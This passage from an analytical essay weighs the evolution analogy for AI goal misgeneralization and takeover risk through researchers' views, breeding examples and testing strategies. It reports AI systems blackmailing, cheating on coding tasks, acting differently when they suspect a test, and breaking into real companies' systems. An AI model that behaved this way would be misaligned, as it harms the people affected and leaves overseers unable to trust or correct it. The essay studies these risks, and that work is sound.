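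The weak conclusion hardly depends on evidence from evolution any more, because the agent that ran past the coin demonstrates it in a trained system. The strong conclusion requires much more evidence than one species whose desires diverged from fitness, since a single case can't show how often such divergence happens or how bad the results usually are.

*Thou Art Godshatter* gives a reason to expect AI to turn out differently. It attributes the human outcome mainly to evolution's stupidity and suggests that a human engineer would have replaced the old rewards with an explicit goal. The 2025 book argues that developers grow AI systems through training and do not engineer their goals, so this reason would not apply. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely training resembles selection.

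### Generations and lifetimes

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the resemblance is poor. Selection changes genes, and genes set only a brain's starting structure and what it will find rewarding. The brain then learns from experience over a lifetime. A person who tries ice cream and enjoys it becomes more likely to eat it again, which is what reward normally does, so Pope concludes that nothing has misgeneralized. He also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. An ancestral forager and a modern city dweller are separate learners of the same kind, trained on different experiences.

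Barnett and colleagues also argue that selection can shape motives only coarsely, because the genome holds far less information than the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly, as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. They think this makes a trained system's behaviour fairly predictable, just as a child raised in a culture that considers it immoral to charge interest on loans will very probably come to agree.

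In a discussion with Pope, one reader replied that language models also go through two stages. Long training determines how a model interprets text, and the model then adapts to what it reads in a single conversation. If the conversation corresponds to a lifetime, training corresponds to evolution. The reader added that training shares several of the faults Pope sees in evolution. It makes a huge number of tiny changes, and developers train models to predict text because that is easy to arrange, although they mostly want to use the models for something else.

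The same reader agreed with Pope that a person who learns to like ice cream has learned what the reward reinforced, but thought the reward itself could still be wrong, as in reward misspecification. This affects how to fix the problem more than how risky it is. A developer who sees a system acquiring a bad habit can change its reward or training data, whereas natural selection can't correct a person's taste for sugar within their lifetime.

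Pope's objection to ice cream as an example of goal misgeneralization is correct, but it does not show that direct training avoids the failure. Gradient descent adjusted the coin-game agent directly, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. The agent is also a counterexample to Barnett and colleagues' claim that "you do get what you train for".

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, takes a position in between. Like Pope, he compares a person's lifetime to an AI's training, and evolution to the engineers who write the learning code and the reward. But he accepts evolution as an example of a process whose products need not explicitly want what it selects for, which is close to the weak conclusion. Under this analogy, the human case is a warning about how hard it is for engineers to write a reward that produces the motives they want.

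### Fitness as a standard

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI safety, disputes the first step of the argument. He says that selection has no fixed target, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at the time. To show this, he imagines someone breeding moths for paleness. The pale form of a gene makes up 60% of the copies in the population and the dark form 40%. The breeder mates all the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the pale form leaves 45 copies for each one it had before, and the dark form leaves 32.5. With $p$ as the pale form's share and $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the two fitnesses, its new share is

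$$p'=\frac{p\,w_1}{p\,w_1+(1-p)\,w_2}=\frac{0.6\times 45}{0.6\times 45+0.4\times 32.5}=0.675$$

The breeder was trying to get pale moths. The numbers 45 and 32.5 describe how strongly the breeder favoured paleness, and calling them the aim would be strange.

Natural selection can also stop favouring a trait it once favoured. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote kill off their rivals. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and once the toxin disappears, so does making the antidote. When the antidote is lost too, the population is vulnerable to the toxin again. By contrast, AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go, was rewarded for the same thing, winning, throughout its training. Sotala therefore expects an AI system to acquire its trainers' goal more reliably than people acquired a desire for fitness.

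He also argues that people still have the particular desires that selection favoured, including a desire for children. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. People limited their families before contraception existed, and some foragers have long done so by killing or neglecting infants.

One critic replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because it comes after a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. The critic added that a man can have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with almost no effort, yet hardly any men try. *A lot of people want kids*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point and adds that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Sotala answers that ancestral men had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them.

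That answer does not refute the weak conclusion. People can keep desires that selection favoured for their effects at the time, even after those desires start to have different effects, whether or not fitness was a single target. Sotala is more persuasive against the idea that people's desires have become unrecognizable. Another critic argued that general drives can produce entirely new behaviour, as when curiosity and compassion led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala replied that people from any period would have understood the motive, and that we would mostly be happy with an AI whose drives carried over to new situations in this way.

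Pope applies similar reasoning to a simulated mouse that kept going to the usual corner of its maze after the cheese had moved. He sees this behavior as consistent, since the mouse repeated the movements that training had rewarded. But no one could have predicted from a record of those movements which goal the mouse would later pursue.

Jacob Cannell accepts fitness as the standard and argues that humans have met it exceptionally well. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he scores species by the number of gene copies they have made, giving a typical great ape species 1 and humans more than 10,000. If intelligence commonly turned species away from reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to have found traces of other intelligent species that died out, but they have found none.

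His critics reply that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, which need not increase the population's size. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but cause conflicts that lower everyone's breeding success, by 20% once the whole species carries the gene. The gene spreads because its carriers always leave more offspring than the rest. Once every animal carries it, the average number of descendants each one leaves has fallen from 1 to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the population shrinks by 12% a generation.

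Cannell considers this detail irrelevant unless it turns humanity's high score into a failure. He judges the outcome by whether the species has done well, while his critics judge it by whether individuals try to spread their genes. For AI, a good average would be reassuring if there were many systems and those with good goals could restrain the rest. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, Cannell agrees that his comparison fails, and that disaster becomes more likely, if the first AI to cross some threshold of ability suddenly takes over the world.

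### Breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers animal breeding a better analogy for training than natural selection is, because breeders, like developers, decide which traits to select for. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He also thinks that if the smartest of the friendly ones ran the breeding programme carefully, it might keep working until people's abilities were far beyond those of anyone alive today.

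The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar case with dogs. Breeders have selected strongly against aggression towards people, and most dogs are friendly. In his terms, AI is still domesticated because people decide which systems to build and release. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on the same theme, agrees that superintelligent systems "going feral" and reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

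*Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, another 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes a breeding programme that went wrong. Poultry breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs, but some of those hens laid more because they dominated the others. Their descendants were so aggressive that farmers had to clip their beaks or cage them separately. Researchers then bred from the most productive groups of hens instead of individuals. Within six generations, average survival rose from 160 days to 348, and the mass of eggs per hen rose from 5.3 kg to 13.3 kg.

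This resembles reward misspecification more than goal misgeneralization. The breeders measured each hen's eggs when they wanted a productive flock, and selecting on the right measure corrected the problem. One reader of the essay objected that the experimenters had set out to produce this effect, and that hens are unusual in living packed in tiny cages. Ordinary breeding has steadily raised the yields of crops and livestock. By the essay's own account, American cows doubled their milk output between 1905 and 1965, and had doubled it again by 2007.

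A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, answered Christiano with the example of the tiger's coat. Tigers are bright orange, which is good camouflage because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection determined how a tiger looks to its prey but put no limit on how it looks to anything else. Developers can likewise shape only what they test. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal that varies in familiar ways, produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. An AI system could vary in many more ways that nobody is checking.

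A critic of this reply pointed out that networks are not equally likely to learn every rule that fits their training data, because training favours simple rules. Developers can also train a network on billions of examples, which gives them far more control than a breeder has. The critic still finds the prospect of superintelligence terrifying, because developers may not know which examples would teach the behaviour they want. This describes the problem better than the tiger example does. Favouring simple rules also doesn't ensure that a network learns the intended one, since "go right" was a simple rule in the coin game.

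### Can anyone predict what a trained system will want?

Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that the strong conclusion yields no testable predictions about existing AI systems. *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a comic dialogue, mocks the same gap through a character who promises empirical evidence about AI and then starts talking about human evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from real AI systems in an online appendix to their book, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, models that cheat on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They see signs of alien drives in these cases. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, and that most chatbots rarely do such things.

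Readers of their essay made two good replies. One was that some risks might appear only in systems more capable than today's, so their absence now would not refute an argument about the future. The other was that a superintelligence would not need alien goals to be dangerous, since a very powerful person with ordinary selfish goals would be too.

The argument's weak conclusion can be tested. It predicts that some systems with correct rewards will pursue the wrong goal, and the coin game and the experiments that followed it have confirmed this. The charge that nobody can test the argument fits the strong conclusion better, because almost any strange behaviour would count as evidence that AI goals are unpredictable. Researchers could still test that claim by forecasting how a system will behave in new settings and then checking. Brown and Young did something close to this with their maze agents.

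In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection, that the argument proves too much. Culture and selection will also change what people's descendants want, so if nobody can foresee the desires of a changed mind, people today should expect their own descendants to be as dangerous as AI. Some people he spoke to replied that AI will change faster and that human desires are harder to reshape. Hanson answers that culture can change people quickly and that their desires are quite pliable.

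His objection is strong against the claim that training reveals nothing about later goals, but weaker against a claim about how much it reveals. This is because future people will probably inherit brains much like ours, while AI systems may not share any such similarity with us.

In a discussion of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argued that ice cream, sucralose and contraception were predictable. He reasoned that an animal with limited abilities needs a way to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding energy. Its detector can check only a few features, and selection will have tuned it to the distinctions that mattered in the past, so something new with the same features will trigger it. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for simple cases but not for the peacock's tail, and that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from first principles.

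Yudkowsky and Soares also use the peacock's tail, but it shows only that selection can produce surprising results. It is a poor example of goals diverging from fitness because a large tail can raise a male's fitness by attracting mates, even though it makes him easier for predators to catch.

### What trapped animals add

The animal evidence supports Lieder, within limits. Once biologists knew that mayflies find water by its horizontally polarized light, they had good reason to expect solar panels, glass buildings and dark cars to mislead them. Peak shift predicts which direction an animal's strongest response will move, though not exactly how far. Traps have identifiable causes, and in several cases people have used knowledge of the cause to make a trap less attractive.

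But biologists had to experiment on mayflies to find the right cue. Nobody could have worked out whether the insects look for polarization, brightness or something else just from knowing that selection favours laying eggs in water. Even after biologists knew the cue, some results surprised them, as in the tests of anti-reflective glass. The least auklets' preference for crests would have been even harder to predict.

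The evidence from animals therefore suggests that people can sometimes foresee how a selected behaviour will fail. It also suggests that knowing what a process selects for is not enough to predict which rule it will produce, so someone has to study the animal or AI system itself. For example, tests of Brown and Young's agents predicted the agents' choices better than an earlier maze experiment would have.

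Evidence from other animals could also help show how often selected behaviour fails in a changed environment. Humans are only one species, and writers chose the human examples because they illustrate a failure. The animal record does not yet provide a rate, because few traps have been proven and the search for them has been limited. A fair estimate would also need to include animals that cope with change.

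Animals offer little support for the claim that failures will be disastrous. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road loses them but does no harm to others, and it can't build a surface that attracts it more strongly. People do design better ways to satisfy their inherited desires, so ice cream and sucralose suit the argument better than asphalt does. AI Frontiers suggests that an AI with the same kind of freedom, if training had rewarded it for human approval, might drug people to make them express happiness. The optimized gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers shows that a search can find such extremes when it isn't restricted to ordinary cases, but that search only varied the inputs to one reward model and took no action in the world.

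### Testing while a system is still weak

Unlike evolution, developers can test a system before releasing it, vary its training and retrain it if it misbehaves. Barnett and colleagues expect this process to make AI safer, as it did cars and planes. They credit it with making OpenAI's language models far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the process will fail at the most important moment. Developers can test their methods only on a system too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do both. Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be a long period in between, when AI systems will be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. Developers could observe and correct problems during that period.

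Human abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards, and Soares has argued that AI abilities may do the same and that good behaviour may not keep up. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in 20 years, nearly all of which used to be lost when its owner died. Even if culture saves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI training loses a far smaller share of its results, so Pope expects no comparable leap from the same cause. He accepts that AI systems could still speed up progress by doing AI research themselves.

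Pope also expects methods for aligning AI to survive such progress. He listed eight of them and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that no advance would cause any of the methods to fail catastrophically. Most of the advances are more efficient ways of building and training models. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a system gains new options, the change that matters in the argument from evolution.

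Gradual progress gives developers more chances to test, but the tests help only if they resemble later use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did well in familiar blackmail scenarios but worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different ones.

The hardest situation to test is one in which the system could seize power and get away with it. Developers can't safely create that situation, so they have to simulate it, and a system that recognizes the simulation may act differently when the opportunity is real. Systems can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Claude models did when they broke into real companies' systems that they took to be part of an exercise. Intermediate systems with some real power would provide better evidence if their mistakes are small enough to correct and more powerful systems fail in similar ways.
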